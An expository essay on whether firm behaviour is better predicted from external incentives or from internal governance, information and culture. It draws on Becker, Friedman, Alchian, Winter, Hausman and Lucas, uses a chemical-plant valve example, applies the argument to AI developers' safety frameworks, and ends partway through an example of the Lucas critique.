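# Explaining and Predicting Company Behaviour: Profit Incentives or Internal Mechanisms

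## What incentive explanations and mechanism explanations are

People usually explain or predict a company's behaviour in one of two ways. Some examine its incentives, meaning the prices, contracts, fines and damage to reputation it faces. Others examine its internal mechanisms, meaning who makes the decisions, what those people know, and what their colleagues treat as normal. The two approaches often lead to the same conclusion. The dispute is over whether someone who has analysed the incentives properly still needs to study the mechanisms.

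Incentive and mechanism explanations can lead to different predictions. For example, a new government safety rule might require every chemical plant to have a second shut-off valve on each storage tank by January. Will a given company obey?

An outsider can predict whether a company will install the valves a new rule requires from the price of the valves, the size of the fine and the number of plants inspected each year. If ignoring the rule is cheaper, the outsider predicts that the company will ignore it. Somebody who knows the company might predict differently. Perhaps the head of engineering orders the valves in the week the rule comes out, because the company has always built to code and nobody there works out the odds of an inspection. The outsider can also be wrong in the other direction. Even if the fine is ruinous and the inspectors are thorough, the plant may miss the deadline because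 the notice went to a manager who had left.

### The compliance rule

The outsider's arithmetic comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as burglary. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), Becker traced the idea to a parking problem. Late for a student's oral examination, he weighed the chance of a ticket, the size of the penalty and the price of a car park, and left the car on the street illegally. (He got no ticket.)

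An offence that brings a gain *Y* and a probability *p* of a punishment worth *f* has an expected utility of *p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*), where U converts money into satisfaction. For a firm that cares only about profit and is indifferent to risk, satisfaction is just money, so the expression simplifies to *Y* − *p* × *f*. If the offence is breaking a safety rule, *Y* is the money the firm saves by not obeying. Such a firm therefore obeys when obeying costs less than the expected penalty, *p* × *f*.

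Suppose the valves cost $2m, the penalty is $5m and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected penalty is $0.5m, so the firm saves $1.5m on average by not fitting them, and the prediction is that it disobeys. If the chance of detection rises above 40%, the expected penalty exceeds $2m and the prediction is that the firm complies. A regulator who cannot raise detection above 10% would need a penalty of more than $20m to get the same result. If a firm that is caught must pay the $5m fine and then fit the valves anyway, being caught costs $7m, and the detection threshold drops to about 29%.

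*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same rule to companies that hold personal data under Indian law, and adds a loss of reputation to the fine. Its illustrative figures are 10 crore rupees (100 million) a year for compliance, a 250-crore fine, a 100-crore reputational loss and a 15% chance that a breach both happens and leads to a sanction. On these figures, not complying costs 52.5 crore on average, about five times the cost of complying, and the two costs would be equal if the chance were only 2.9%. The book concludes that the fines are already large enough and that the weak point is the regulator's capacity to detect breaches. This follows only if the actual chance is below that break-even figure, which is quite possible, since a careless company may go years without a breach.

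The profit-only rule is narrower than Becker's theory. His equation for the number of offences has a catch-all term for influences other than the probability and severity of punishment, such as a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. His theory can therefore accommodate a firm full of people who dislike breaking the law, but the profit-only rule can't because it drops that term.

The short version also treats obedience as a yes-or-no matter, but a company can keep to the letter of a law while avoiding its purpose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) compares estimates of the cost of bringing an AI system into line with the European Union's AI Act, up to €400,000, with maximum penalties of €35m or 7% of global revenue. High costs give companies a reason to escape as many of the requirements as they can, while heavy penalties give them a reason to stay within the wording. Companies are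 therefore likely to follow the wording and avoid the purpose, in which case predicting that they "will comply" is correct but not very informative.

### The two kinds of explanation

An incentive explanation explains a firm's conduct by citing only the rewards and penalties the firm faces and assuming that the firm responds to them, so the analyst does not have to interview staff. *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016) summarises a philosophical defence of this procedure, in which the analyst deduces an actor's interests from the position it occupies. The theory of the firm is a standard example, because many different sets of beliefs and desires inside a company could produce the same profit-seeking conduct. On this view, the firm need only behave as though someone had calculated the most profitable action (as-if maximisation), perhaps because firms that earn less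 tend to disappear (selection).

A mechanism explanation traces how the conduct came about inside the firm: who decided, by what procedure, on what information, and under what norms. The word "mechanism" comes from the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* quotes Stuart Glennan's early definition of a mechanism as a complex system that produces some behaviour through the interaction of its parts; in a company, those parts are mostly people.

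Ylikoski's *Social Mechanisms* describes a scheme from the sociologist James Coleman that breaks such an account into steps. An outside condition changes what people believe, want or are able to do; they act on it; and their separate actions combine into a collective result. In the valve example, the rule changes what certain managers know and fear, each of them responds, and their combined responses determine whether the plant has valves. Coleman thought social scientists were weakest on the last step, because collective results rarely match what the individuals wanted. The LessWrong essay *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* makes the same point about companies. If managers hire selectively, compartmentalize unwelcome information and leave each dissenter to object alone, a company can take a risk that every one of its employees would have preferred to avoid. The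 essay presents these as possibilities and asks readers with inside knowledge which of them happen.

Mechanism explanations are easy to fake, as Ylikoski warns. Somebody who blames a leak on "poor safety culture" has only named an effect, and still has to explain who kept quiet about what, and why. Even a detailed account may only show how the event could have happened. Several such accounts usually fit the known facts, so the investigator needs evidence that rules out the others. Incentive explanations need less evidence, which is a large part of their appeal.

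The two kinds of explanation can both be true of the same conduct. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, imagines a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, so they don't explain why it rolls straight, but they do explain why it would keep rolling straight if something knocked it. Pettit thinks self-interest often works like this: people act from habit or custom, and consider their own interests only when something alerts them to a problem. He had non-market behaviour mainly in mind, but the idea also applies to a company that inspects its tanks every month because it always has. Habit explains the inspections, while incentives explain what would happen if they suddenly cost ten times as much and the finance department noticed.

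### Incentives inside the firm

Arguments about companies often run two distinctions together. One separates incentives from other causes, such as habit, error or conviction. The other separates what lies outside the firm from what lies inside it. They cut across each other:

| | Incentives | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the firm | A fine for missing valves; customers who leave after a leak | A rule so badly worded that managers misread it |
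| Inside the firm | A plant manager's bonus for output; fear of dismissal | A habit of building to code; a notice on the wrong desk |

Managers' bonuses cause most of the confusion between incentive explanations and mechanism explanations. A bonus is an incentive, but it is internal to the company, so an outsider who studies only fines and prices will miss it.

If the chance of detection in the valve example rises to 60%, the expected penalty becomes $3m, and the company would save money by fitting the valves. But fitting them means shutting the plant for two weeks, and the plant manager would lose a $50,000 bonus for output. The manager leaves the valves in the warehouse because the company would pay any fine, and the manager expects to have moved to another job before inspectors turn up.

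Economists call this an agency problem, meaning a gap between what benefits the firm and what benefits the managers or workers who act for it. Jensen and Meckling (1976) open *Theory of the Firm* with Adam Smith's remark that directors who manage other people's money will not watch over it as anxiously as partners watch their own. They describe a principal who engages an agent and hands over some power to decide. If both look after their own interests, the agent will sometimes act against the principal's. The principal can spend money on monitoring and the agent can spend money on guarantees of good conduct, but some divergence normally remains. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of those two outlays and the loss from the remaining divergence. Their analysis deals with owners and top managers, but they say the problem exists at every level of management. *The Lessons of Michael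 C. Jensen* (2025) restates the central idea more broadly, saying that people in organisations have different interests, that the conflicts between them are costly, and that different forms of organisation keep those costs down for different activities.

Everyone in the story of the plant manager responds sensibly to incentives, but the story isn't an incentive explanation as defined above, because the rewards and penalties facing the company favoured the opposite outcome. Predicting what happened requires knowing the terms of the bonus, which are internal to the company. Finding such a bonus therefore doesn't refute economics, but an economist who uses one to explain the company's behaviour is already looking inside what Jensen and Meckling call the "black box" of the firm.

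Jensen and Meckling would object to the table's rows. They regard a firm as a legal fiction, a meeting point for contracts with workers, lenders, suppliers and customers, and think it makes little sense to ask which of these are inside it. This objection matters less for prediction, where a practical line can separate what an outsider can learn from published prices and penalties and what requires access to the firm's people and records. Jensen and Meckling also point out that people often think of companies as persons with intentions, a mistake they rarely make about the wheat market, so phrases like "the company decided" should be read with caution.

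### Governance, information and culture

Internal mechanisms include governance, information and culture as well as pay. Governance is the set of formal rules on who in or over a firm may decide, veto, inspect or dismiss. Information is what decision-makers know when they decide, including what their subordinates choose to tell them. Culture is the firm's unwritten, shared norms about what people do, say and reward.

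Governance, information flow and culture are separate mechanisms, and any of them can fail while the others are sound. Suppose the company's governance rules give its head of safety the right to stop the plant. That right will do little if the head of safety learns about tank pressures only from the plant manager's monthly report. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and depends on who holds the information. Even if the head of safety gets live readings from every tank, the plant may keep running through a warning if everyone on site regards stopping production as a betrayal of colleagues.

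Researchers don't always separate culture from governance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and put risk culture under governance, alongside audit and board oversight. This is reasonable for scoring documents, but it could hide a difference in the evidence available for prediction, since anyone can read a veto in a company's charter, while norms show up mainly in what people do when a deadline is close. A company may also have more than one culture. An OpenAI employee commenting on the LessWrong essay wrote that the company had roughly doubled in size every year, and that recruits from Google and Amazon had formed enclaves that kept their old employers' ways.

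### What it means for incentives to be a substitute

Collecting this inside detail takes time and access. Someone who knows a company's incentives can skip that work when it would not change their prediction.

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, describes what he calls conditional irrelevance. Detailed facts about a system may affect an outcome, but sometimes, once a few coarser facts are fixed, further variation in the details makes no difference to it. He gives the example of a gas, whose large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the positions of individual molecules once its temperature and other thermodynamic quantities are fixed. He admits that this is only almost true. The molecules still produce the gas's behaviour, just as people inside a firm always make its decisions. The claim that incentives are a substitute means only that, with the cost, the penalty and the chance of detection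 fixed, different people would have made the same decision.

Woodward stresses that irrelevance is relative to the question. Who runs the engineering department may be irrelevant to whether the valves go in, but it may determine whether they go in by November or on the last day of December. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, also allows for partial irrelevance, where only some of the lower-level details matter. An analyst might then need to know about the bonus scheme but could safely ignore the rest.

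How much inside facts can affect a prediction depends partly on the margin between the expected penalty and the cost of complying. With detection at 90%, the expected penalty for the missing valves is $4.5m against a cost of $2m, so the company's lawyers would have to put the chance of detection at less than half its true value before disobeying looked cheaper. With detection at 45%, an underestimate of six percentage points is enough, so it is well worth finding out what the lawyers believe. A wide margin protects a prediction against such misjudgements, but not against the lost notice, and only a little against the plant manager who will have moved on. The arithmetic alone therefore cannot establish that knowing a company's incentives is a substitute for knowing the inside facts, because that depends on how often such things happen in real firms.

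For AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, the answer affects how the law should be written. Most of their safety promises are in safety frameworks, published documents that say which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards those capabilities trigger. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks they examined a median score of 18%, and found commitments so vague that it is hard to predict from them what a company would do, or even who would have the final say. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1m each time a developer violates its own framework. By the compliance rule, a fine of that size cannot by itself deter a single violation that saves the developer more than $1m, even if detection is certain. Anyone who expects developers to comply in such cases must therefore be relying on lost reputation, on customers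 who pay for safety (as the profit-only model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes), or on something inside the company. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) proposes a licensing scheme that works purely through expected gains and losses, and acknowledges that this assumes developers behave rationally. If they do, legislators can concentrate on penalties and detection. If they don't, legislators also have to consider who can stop a model's release and whether that person sees the test results in time.

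## The theoretical case that incentives are enough

The theory that incentives are enough to predict a firm's conduct began as a defence of economics. In economists' models, firms know their costs and demand exactly and always choose the most profitable output. But when critics asked businessmen how they made decisions, they heard about habits and customary mark-ups. Milton Friedman, Armen Alchian and Gary Becker all accepted that people don't calculate the way the models assume, and each gave a different reason why this need not matter.

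### Friedman's billiard player

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that a theory should be judged by whether it predicts well enough for its purpose, and better than its rivals. Realistic assumptions can't replace this test, because every theory leaves out almost everything. A fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes. Economists include costs and ignore eye colour because costs affect traders' behaviour more, which economists can learn only by comparing predictions. Friedman saw little use in surveys of businessmen, which he compared to asking octogenarians to explain their long lives.

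Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that he knows the relevant mathematics, measures the angles by eye and solves the equations instantly. The player does none of this, and if asked, he may say that he just figures it out. The assumption still predicts his shots because he would not be an expert unless he could somehow get much the same results. Friedman argues that firms likewise behave as if they had worked out the most profitable course, whatever their managers say about how they set prices.

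The analogy depends on the player being an expert, since the equations would be a poor guide to the shots of a beginner. Friedman therefore needs a reason to think that firms are good at making money, and he finds it in selection. The argument has four steps:

1. Firms make decisions in all sorts of ways, including by habit and by chance.
2. Firms whose decisions happen to be close to the most profitable ones gain resources and expand, while the others lose resources.
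3. Most of the firms in business at any time therefore act as if they were maximising their returns.
4. An analyst can predict what they will do by working out what would pay best, without knowing how any of them decides.

Friedman himself qualifies the second step, noting that a firm that loses money can carry on if outsiders keep supplying more. The second step also doesn't fully support the third. If firms that do better expand, the average firm should improve, but its conduct could still be far from the best possible.

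Friedman thought the record of successful predictions was even more important evidence than selection. He wrote that economists had applied the profit-maximising assumption to countless problems and had repeatedly failed to contradict its implications. He admitted that this record was very hard to document because it was scattered across memoranda and articles on particular problems, which is awkward for someone who wants to judge theories by their predictions alone.

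Friedman also accepted that a model works only in some circumstances. The formula for a body falling in a vacuum works well for a ball dropped from a roof but very badly for a feather. Similarly, to predict how a permanent tax increase would affect cigarette prices, he would treat cigarette companies as perfect competitors, meaning firms too small to influence the price. The same assumption would have failed during the Second World War, when the government capped prices while costs rose. Perfect competitors would have cut production, but the real companies largely kept to the legal price and produced considerably more. Friedman attributed this to their wish to protect their market share and the prestige of their brands. An excess-profits tax made maintaining a brand cheaper, because the money spent on it reduced the tax bill.

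The wartime case shows that an analyst can pick the wrong incentives. It doesn't show that anyone needed to study the companies from the inside, because both of Friedman's explanations cite only incentives. Friedman says economists would have seen the problem beforehand, but he was writing after the war, and he thought the skill of judging where a model applies came only with experience. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that Friedman's test gives too little guidance about new circumstances.

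### Alchian's travellers

Three years before Friedman's essay, Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, made a more modest argument from selection. He thought "maximise profit" was a useless instruction for anyone who can't foresee the future. Suppose one plan has a higher average return but might lose a fortune, while another has a lower average return but is fairly safe. Neither is the profit-maximising plan. A manager can prefer one, but nobody will know which earns more until afterwards.

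In Alchian's account, a firm that realises positive profits survives, whether its managers are brilliant or lucky. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, so it can survive even when every firm performs poorly. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a collection on evolutionary theories of strategy points out that this claim is much milder than Friedman's, because it predicts relatively good conduct rather than the best.

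Alchian illustrated the idea with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be once the other drivers run out of petrol, without asking anyone about their plans. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, some drivers stranded there can set off again, so the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has changed route.

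Alchian's business example is a rise in wages. Suppose every employer truthfully tells a researcher that higher wages have made no difference to how many people they employ. Firms that happen to use less labour and more machinery now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive. The average firm then uses less labour, as the textbook predicts, even though no firm has adjusted anything. Alchian concluded that questionnaires about how managers decide couldn't refute the standard theory.

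This argument is limited to predicting what a population of firms will look like. Alchian says explicitly that it doesn't imply that any particular firm will change. A regulator who applied his reasoning to the rule about shut-off valves might predict that most chemical plants will have the valves in twenty years' time, because plants without them keep losing money to fines. The regulator couldn't use it to predict whether a given company will fit them by January. This limitation will matter to a regulator who oversees only five plants, though it may not matter to one who oversees a thousand.

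Luck also makes it hard to learn from the firms that survive. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand. A company that has lasted a century may likewise have done something right, or it may just have been lucky. To tell which, we would need to know how many companies started and what risks they took.

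Alchian uses the case of firms acting at random to show how much selection could do alone, not because he believes they really act that way. He then adds people who try to make money without being able to calculate how, and who mostly copy others. He regards conventional mark-ups and accounting ratios as imitations of what worked for somebody else, even when they look irrational because managers can't justify them. Some firms copy badly and find an improvement by accident. Others use trial and error, which is less reliable than it sounds. Alchian compares it to a near-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the heap. If conditions keep changing, a firm also can't tell whether its last experiment helped.

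Copying successful companies is a poor way to learn to guard against rare disasters. Suppose that precautions slow a chemical company's growth by half a percentage point a year, and that a company without them has a 1% chance each year of an accident that destroys it. The precautions are worth having. After twenty years, though, about 82% of the careless companies have had no accident, and each of them is about 10% larger than a careful company that started at the same size. The careless companies have fallen behind as a group once the destroyed ones are counted, but a manager looking for successful firms to imitate will see mostly careless ones at the top. Selection therefore favours precautions while imitation favours carelessness, and imitation could easily have the stronger effect in the first twenty years.

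### Becker's random shoppers

Friedman's and Alchian's arguments both depend on badly run firms shrinking or closing. Becker found that limited means can produce orderly behaviour even if nobody goes out of business. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), he considered shoppers who choose at random from what they can afford.

Suppose many shoppers each have $100 to divide at random between two goods, both priced at $1. One buys 93 units of the first good and 7 of the second, another buys 12 and 88, and on average they buy 50 of each. The price of the first good then doubles to $2. A shopper who spends everything on it gets only 50 units, so purchases range from 0 to 50 and average 25. Demand for the good has halved, even though no shopper considered its price.

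Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives the general formula. A shopper with income *I* who spends a random share *a* of it on a good with price *p* gets *a* × *I* / *p* units. Average purchases are therefore the average share multiplied by *I* / *p*, which falls whenever *p* rises. Becker made every share equally likely, so the average was one half, but Peck shows that the result holds for any distribution of shares whose average is strictly between zero and one. Shoppers who spend an average of 70% of their money on the first good would cut their purchases from 70 units to 35 if its price doubled. The formula assumes that the higher price doesn't change the shares.

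Some of the fall happens because the price rise makes the shoppers poorer, but Becker's result holds even if they are compensated. With $150, they could afford the old average basket of 50 units at $2 and 50 at $1. If they choose at random, however, they will buy an average of 37.5 units of the first good and 75 of the second, because the range of affordable baskets has shifted towards the good that is now relatively cheap.

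*The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes Becker's other shoppers as habitual, buying whatever they bought last time for as long as they can. With the compensated budget of $150, anyone who used to buy 50 units of the first good or fewer can carry on as before. The others can no longer afford their old baskets, and those who used to buy more than 75 units have to cut back on the first good itself, because $150 won't buy more than that. Average purchases of it fall again. So impulsive and habitual shoppers both respond to prices in the right direction, provided there are enough of them.

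Becker extended the argument to firms, though somewhat less neatly. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) explains that his firms have no fixed budget but can't make losses for ever. When the price of a product rises, firms can make it profitably in more ways and at more scales, so more of them can stay in the market and supply tends to rise. When the price falls, some have to leave. This holds even if managers choose their output at random within the range that covers their costs.

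The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker's theory still relied on some rationality, because its shoppers take prices as given and somebody has to set those prices sensibly, as Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer reply with an experiment that Gode and Sunder published in 1993. Computer programs traded by making random bids and offers, under a rule that kept them within their budgets. After a few rounds, their prices came close to those that human traders reached, and close to the level at which supply equals demand. At least in that kind of auction, the market's rules largely accounted for the sensible prices that Kirzner expected purposeful traders to produce.

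Becker's theory gives good reason to expect firms to respond to costs in the right direction on average, but it is much less useful for predicting the size of the response. Random shoppers halve their purchases on average when a price doubles, but people with diabetes buy nearly as much insulin as before, and buyers of one brand of apples may switch almost completely to another. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs to know what people want. Becker's argument, like Alchian's, gives no prediction for an individual, since any one random shopper might well buy more after the price rise.

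Becker meant to protect the assumption of rational choice by showing that economists' results would hold without it. *Of Microfoundations* concludes instead that, if they do, the assumption explains nothing, and the explanation must lie in the rules that stop consumers from overspending and firms from making losses indefinitely. Where those rules differ, conduct should differ too. Becker's theory therefore does not apply to a state-owned steelworks whose losses the treasury always covers.

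Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer add that a market can be orderly without being efficient. The usual proof that markets leave everyone as well off as possible assumes that people choose what is best for them, and shoppers who buy at random don't. A regulator who relies on incentives to make firms predictable shouldn't assume the result will also be good.

### Scarcity and the firm

In 1994 the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn turned this line of thought into a general account of when rational choice explanations work. As Protevi summarises their article, such explanations are most credible under scarcity, where people have few real options. An analyst can then explain people's behaviour by their situation. If anyone in a given position would have to act in much the same way, the pattern would be the same with different individuals.

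Satz and Ferejohn's examples are firms in competitive markets, political parties competing for votes, and peasants on the edge of starvation. The peasants avoid risk, whatever their temperaments, because one bad harvest could kill them. Parties are more predictable than voters because a party loses seats if it ignores what wins elections, but voters can ignore their own interests and keep voting. It follows that rational choice theory works best where people have the least choice. Satz and Ferejohn warn against basing a theory of human nature on its success in these cases.

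They don't deny that people have beliefs and desires, or that these cause what people do. They reject the more extreme view that mental states are only convenient fictions for predicting behaviour. A structural explanation must be compatible with at least one account of what individuals think and do, but it doesn't have to say which account is true.

How much scarcity a company faces depends largely on its slack, meaning the profit or funding it has beyond what it needs to survive. Suppose a firm spends 4% of its revenue on something that no customer will pay for and no law requires. If its profit margin was 3%, it now makes a loss, and its managers have to stop or find new money. If its margin was 30%, it can keep spending for decades, and an outsider who looks only at incentives will have trouble predicting whether it will. So on Satz and Ferejohn's account, the case for ignoring what happens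 inside the firm is strong if its margin was 3% and weak if it was 30%.

### How incentives affect decent people

Many people resist incentive explanations because the people they know in large companies don't seem like schemers. Pettit discusses a related philosophical complaint, which he calls the problem of the empty black box and traces to Jon Elster. Social scientists often explain a practice by its benefits without identifying a process by which the benefits would produce it. Pettit finds no sign of such a process for most social customs, though he argues that a custom's benefits can still explain why it would survive a disturbance. Firms are an easier case because competition could supply the missing process.

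*Unconscious Economics*, a LessWrong post, lists three such processes, using the example of people who earn money for each view of their online videos. Some deliberately write sensational titles to earn more. Others make whatever they like and then do more of what worked, so rewards gradually shape their habits (reinforcement). Still others have always written sensational titles, and they gain bigger audiences and more influence while their more sober competitors find it harder to keep going (selection). Titles become more sensational in all three cases, but only the first process requires anyone to intend it.

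The post suggests that reinforcement and selection may matter more than deliberate choice. It gives examples but no measurements, so how much each contributes is unknown. It is still a good reply to someone who says "I wouldn't behave like that", because even if that is true, the job may go to someone who would.

Selection can work through promotion as well as bankruptcy. *Unconscious Economics* describes a sales team that earns commission and loses nothing when customers complain. Pushier salespeople sell more and rise to positions where they set policy. There they may choose pushy policies because they honestly find them sensible. Elsewhere in the company, a middle manager concentrates on a target set by executives who never see how the manager meets it. New employees copy whoever got promoted last. Selective hiring can have a similar effect before anyone starts work, and some critics suspect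 this happens at AI developers.

People can also sincerely describe their conduct in moral terms while their interests sustain it. Pettit mentions American slave-holders, who spoke of their duties in more or less religious language. Economic interest can still explain why slavery was so resilient, and why those who freed their slaves or campaigned against slavery caused only temporary crises before the Civil War.

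Prediction depends heavily on which process is at work, because the processes take different amounts of time. A manager who reads about the new valve rule and works out the expected penalty can respond before the January deadline. Reinforcement can't begin until inspectors have visited and somebody has paid a fine. If the chance of detection is 10% a year, a plant that ignores the rule will go ten years between fines on average, and its managers will meanwhile learn that nothing happens. Selection is slower still, because it works only once careers stall or companies shrink. When a company faces a decision for the first time, only deliberate choice or luck can make its conduct fit the new incentives. So the main attraction of as-if maximisation, that nobody has to calculate, helps least with new rules and rare events.

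Pettit's account of habit weakens this point a little, since the warnings that make people consult their own interests include an unfamiliar situation, a bad experience of a similar one, and seeing peers do better. A new law with a large fine is unfamiliar enough to act as such a warning in most companies, though whether it does in a particular company depends on who hears about it.

### What selection needs

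Selection can only work if firms differ in what they do, each firm keeps its practices for long enough, and the differences have time to add up. The simplest of these conditions is variety. Alchian distinguishes the chance that a practice will survive once tried from the chance that anybody tries it, and notes that only actions firms have tried can succeed. If no chemical company has ever built a plant that makes leaks impossible, competition can't spread the design, however profitable it would be.

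Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected to Friedman's version of the argument, pointing out that selection works only if firms have stable habits, so that the extra profit goes to a firm that will make the same choice again. Friedman had said that it makes no difference whether firms decide by habit or by chance. But if a firm chooses by chance each year, a profitable choice this year gives it more money than its rivals without making it more likely to choose well next year, so its growth does not spread the profitable choice.

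Winter also thought that Alchian had neglected how practices pass from one firm to another. If a firm succeeds without knowing why, its rivals will struggle to learn from it. Firms can also keep practices that cost them money for a long time where competition is weak. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, notes that Winter's essay is much less well known than Friedman's, and that it tried to identify the conditions under which selection would favour firms that maximise profit. Friedman could accept most of these points and still say that such conditions are common, but he would then need evidence about particular industries, which his general argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

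Time is the easiest condition to quantify. Suppose firms with a profitable practice make up 10% of an industry and grow by 12% a year, while the rest grow by 2%. The ratio of users to non-users starts at 1 to 9 and rises by a factor of 1.12/1.02, or about 1.098, every year. The practice covers half the industry when the ratio reaches 1, which takes a little over 23 years (the solution to 1.098^*t* = 9). After five years, it has spread to only 15% of the industry.

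Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption | Years until the practice covers half the industry |
|---|---|
| Users start at 10% and grow by 12% a year, others by 2% | 23 to 24 |
| The same growth rates, but users start at 1% | 49 |
| Users start at 10% but grow by only 7% a year | 46 |
| As in the first row, but 5% of users (by size) drop the practice each year | Never: it levels off at 44% |
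| As in the first row, but 5% of the others (by size) copy the practice each year | Under 8 |

Few safety or compliance practices could change a company's annual growth by as much as ten percentage points, so the true times for them would usually be longer. The fourth row illustrates Winter's point about persistence. If the companies using the practice dropped it at a rate of 10% a year, it would die out even though it remained the more profitable way to run a business.

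The calculation also assumes that profitable firms use their profits to grow. But a profitable firm may pay everything out to its shareholders, and an unprofitable one may expand for years on investors' money. The calculation further assumes that the practice stays profitable for the whole period. If the law or the technology changes after ten years, the fastest-growing firms will be those that suited the old conditions, and their success is not evidence of how they will respond to the new ones.

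Copying is by far the fastest route in the table and the one that depends most on what happens inside the other firms. Somebody there has to notice that a competitor is doing better, work out which of its many practices is responsible, and persuade colleagues to adopt it.

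## The theoretical case for looking inside the firm

Friedman's critics mostly accepted that a theory can make good predictions from false assumptions. They objected to his conclusion that economists therefore don't need to examine the assumptions. People trust a theory because of the predictions it has already made, but they want to use it to predict things that haven't happened yet.

### Hausman's used car

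Hausman (2012), in *Why look under the hood?*, which first appeared in 1992, uses the example of a used car to criticise an argument that he thinks lies behind Friedman's appeal to economists. The argument is that a good theory correctly predicts the things it is meant to explain, so the only test of a theory is whether it predicts them, and the truth of its assumptions is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only test is to drive it, and nothing a mechanic finds under the bonnet could matter. Hardly anybody would buy a car this way, because a test drive covers only a few miles and the buyer cares about the next several years.

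A mechanic's inspection is useful because a buyer can't easily check all of the car's future performance. The same is true of a theory's future predictions. Hausman thinks an inspection is most useful when the owner wants to use the car in new conditions or when it has broken down. For a theory of company behaviour, the new conditions would be a new kind of law, and the breakdown would be a failed prediction.

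Suppose a chemical company has obeyed twenty safety regulations in a row, and obeying each one cost much less than the expected penalty. The compliance rule would have predicted all twenty decisions correctly, but so would the assumption that the head of engineering always builds to code and never looks at the cost. The two give different predictions only when a regulation costs more to obey than to break, and the record contains no such case. Twenty more decisions like these wouldn't help show which explanation is right, but the company's purchasing files might, if they show whether anyone compared the cost of obeying with the penalty.

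Hausman doesn't require assumptions to be perfectly true. A theory of the wheat market can assume that grain is infinitely divisible, just as a driver in Alaska can ignore a broken air conditioner. He also accepts that a long record of success reduces the need for inspection, as with a friend's old Mustang that has run without trouble for seven years. But he thinks economic statistics are harder to interpret than a test drive, so economists have more reason to check a theory's assumptions than a car buyer has to look under the bonnet.

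Simon (1963), in *Problems of Methodology*, argued that the theory's record was weaker than Friedman believed. He split the theory into three claims: businessmen want to maximise profits, they can and do work out how, and market prices and quantities settle at the levels that maximise firms' profits. Friedman's position is that the first two can be false as long as the third is true. But nobody had observed that the third was true. To check it, an economist would have to know the most profitable price and output, which the firms themselves can't work out. Selection doesn't solve the problem, because economists can't identify which firms maximise profits either. There was also a great deal of evidence that the second claim was false.

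Economists can test a weaker claim, that prices and output move in the predicted direction when a tax or a wage changes. This test is useful, but the shoppers in Becker's model, who choose at random, also buy less of a good when its price rises. Predicting the direction correctly therefore can't show that anyone behaves as if maximising.

Melitz (1965), in *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, distinguishes between assumptions that economists use to derive a hypothesis, such as profit maximisation, and assumptions about the conditions of a particular test, such as nothing else having changed. If an assumption about the conditions is false, both successful and failed predictions are weaker evidence about the hypothesis. If profit maximisation is false, a successful prediction gives less support to the hypothesis derived from it. Melitz also rejects Friedman's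 view that a simple theory has to make false assumptions. By his reasoning, an economist who leaves wheat traders' eye colour out of a theory is committed to the view that it doesn't matter, but isn't assuming that traders have no eyes.

Simon suggested replacing Friedman's principle with "continuity of approximation", the principle that if real conditions are close enough to a theory's assumptions, its conclusions will be approximately correct. This principle works better for predicting quantities than yes-or-no decisions. If the true chance of detection in the valve example is 41%, fitting the valves saves the company only $50,000 on average. If a lawyer slightly underestimates that chance and the company decides not to fit the valves, it loses very little money, but the tank has no second valve.

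### The Lucas critique

Economists who prefer to model incentives have an opposing argument about new circumstances. In the 1970s, governments compared policies using large forecasting models made up of equations fitted to past data. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that these models gave good short-term forecasts, but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

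The models took the form *y*(*t*+1) = *F*(*y*(*t*), *x*(*t*), *θ*, *ε*(*t*)), where *y* is the state of the economy, *x* includes government policy, *ε* is chance, and *θ* is a set of numbers estimated from the past, such as how much households spend out of an extra dollar of income. To compare policies, economists changed *x* and kept *θ* the same. But *θ* summarises people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, including about what the government will do. A new policy can therefore change *θ* as well as *x*.

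One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. A simplified version, which ignores the tax on profits, shows why expectations matter. Suppose a company pays 14% a year for capital, and a $1m machine loses 15% of its value each year. Having the machine for a year costs $290,000, made up of $140,000 for capital and $150,000 in lost value. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of every machine, new or used, by a tenth, so the annual cost falls to $261,000.

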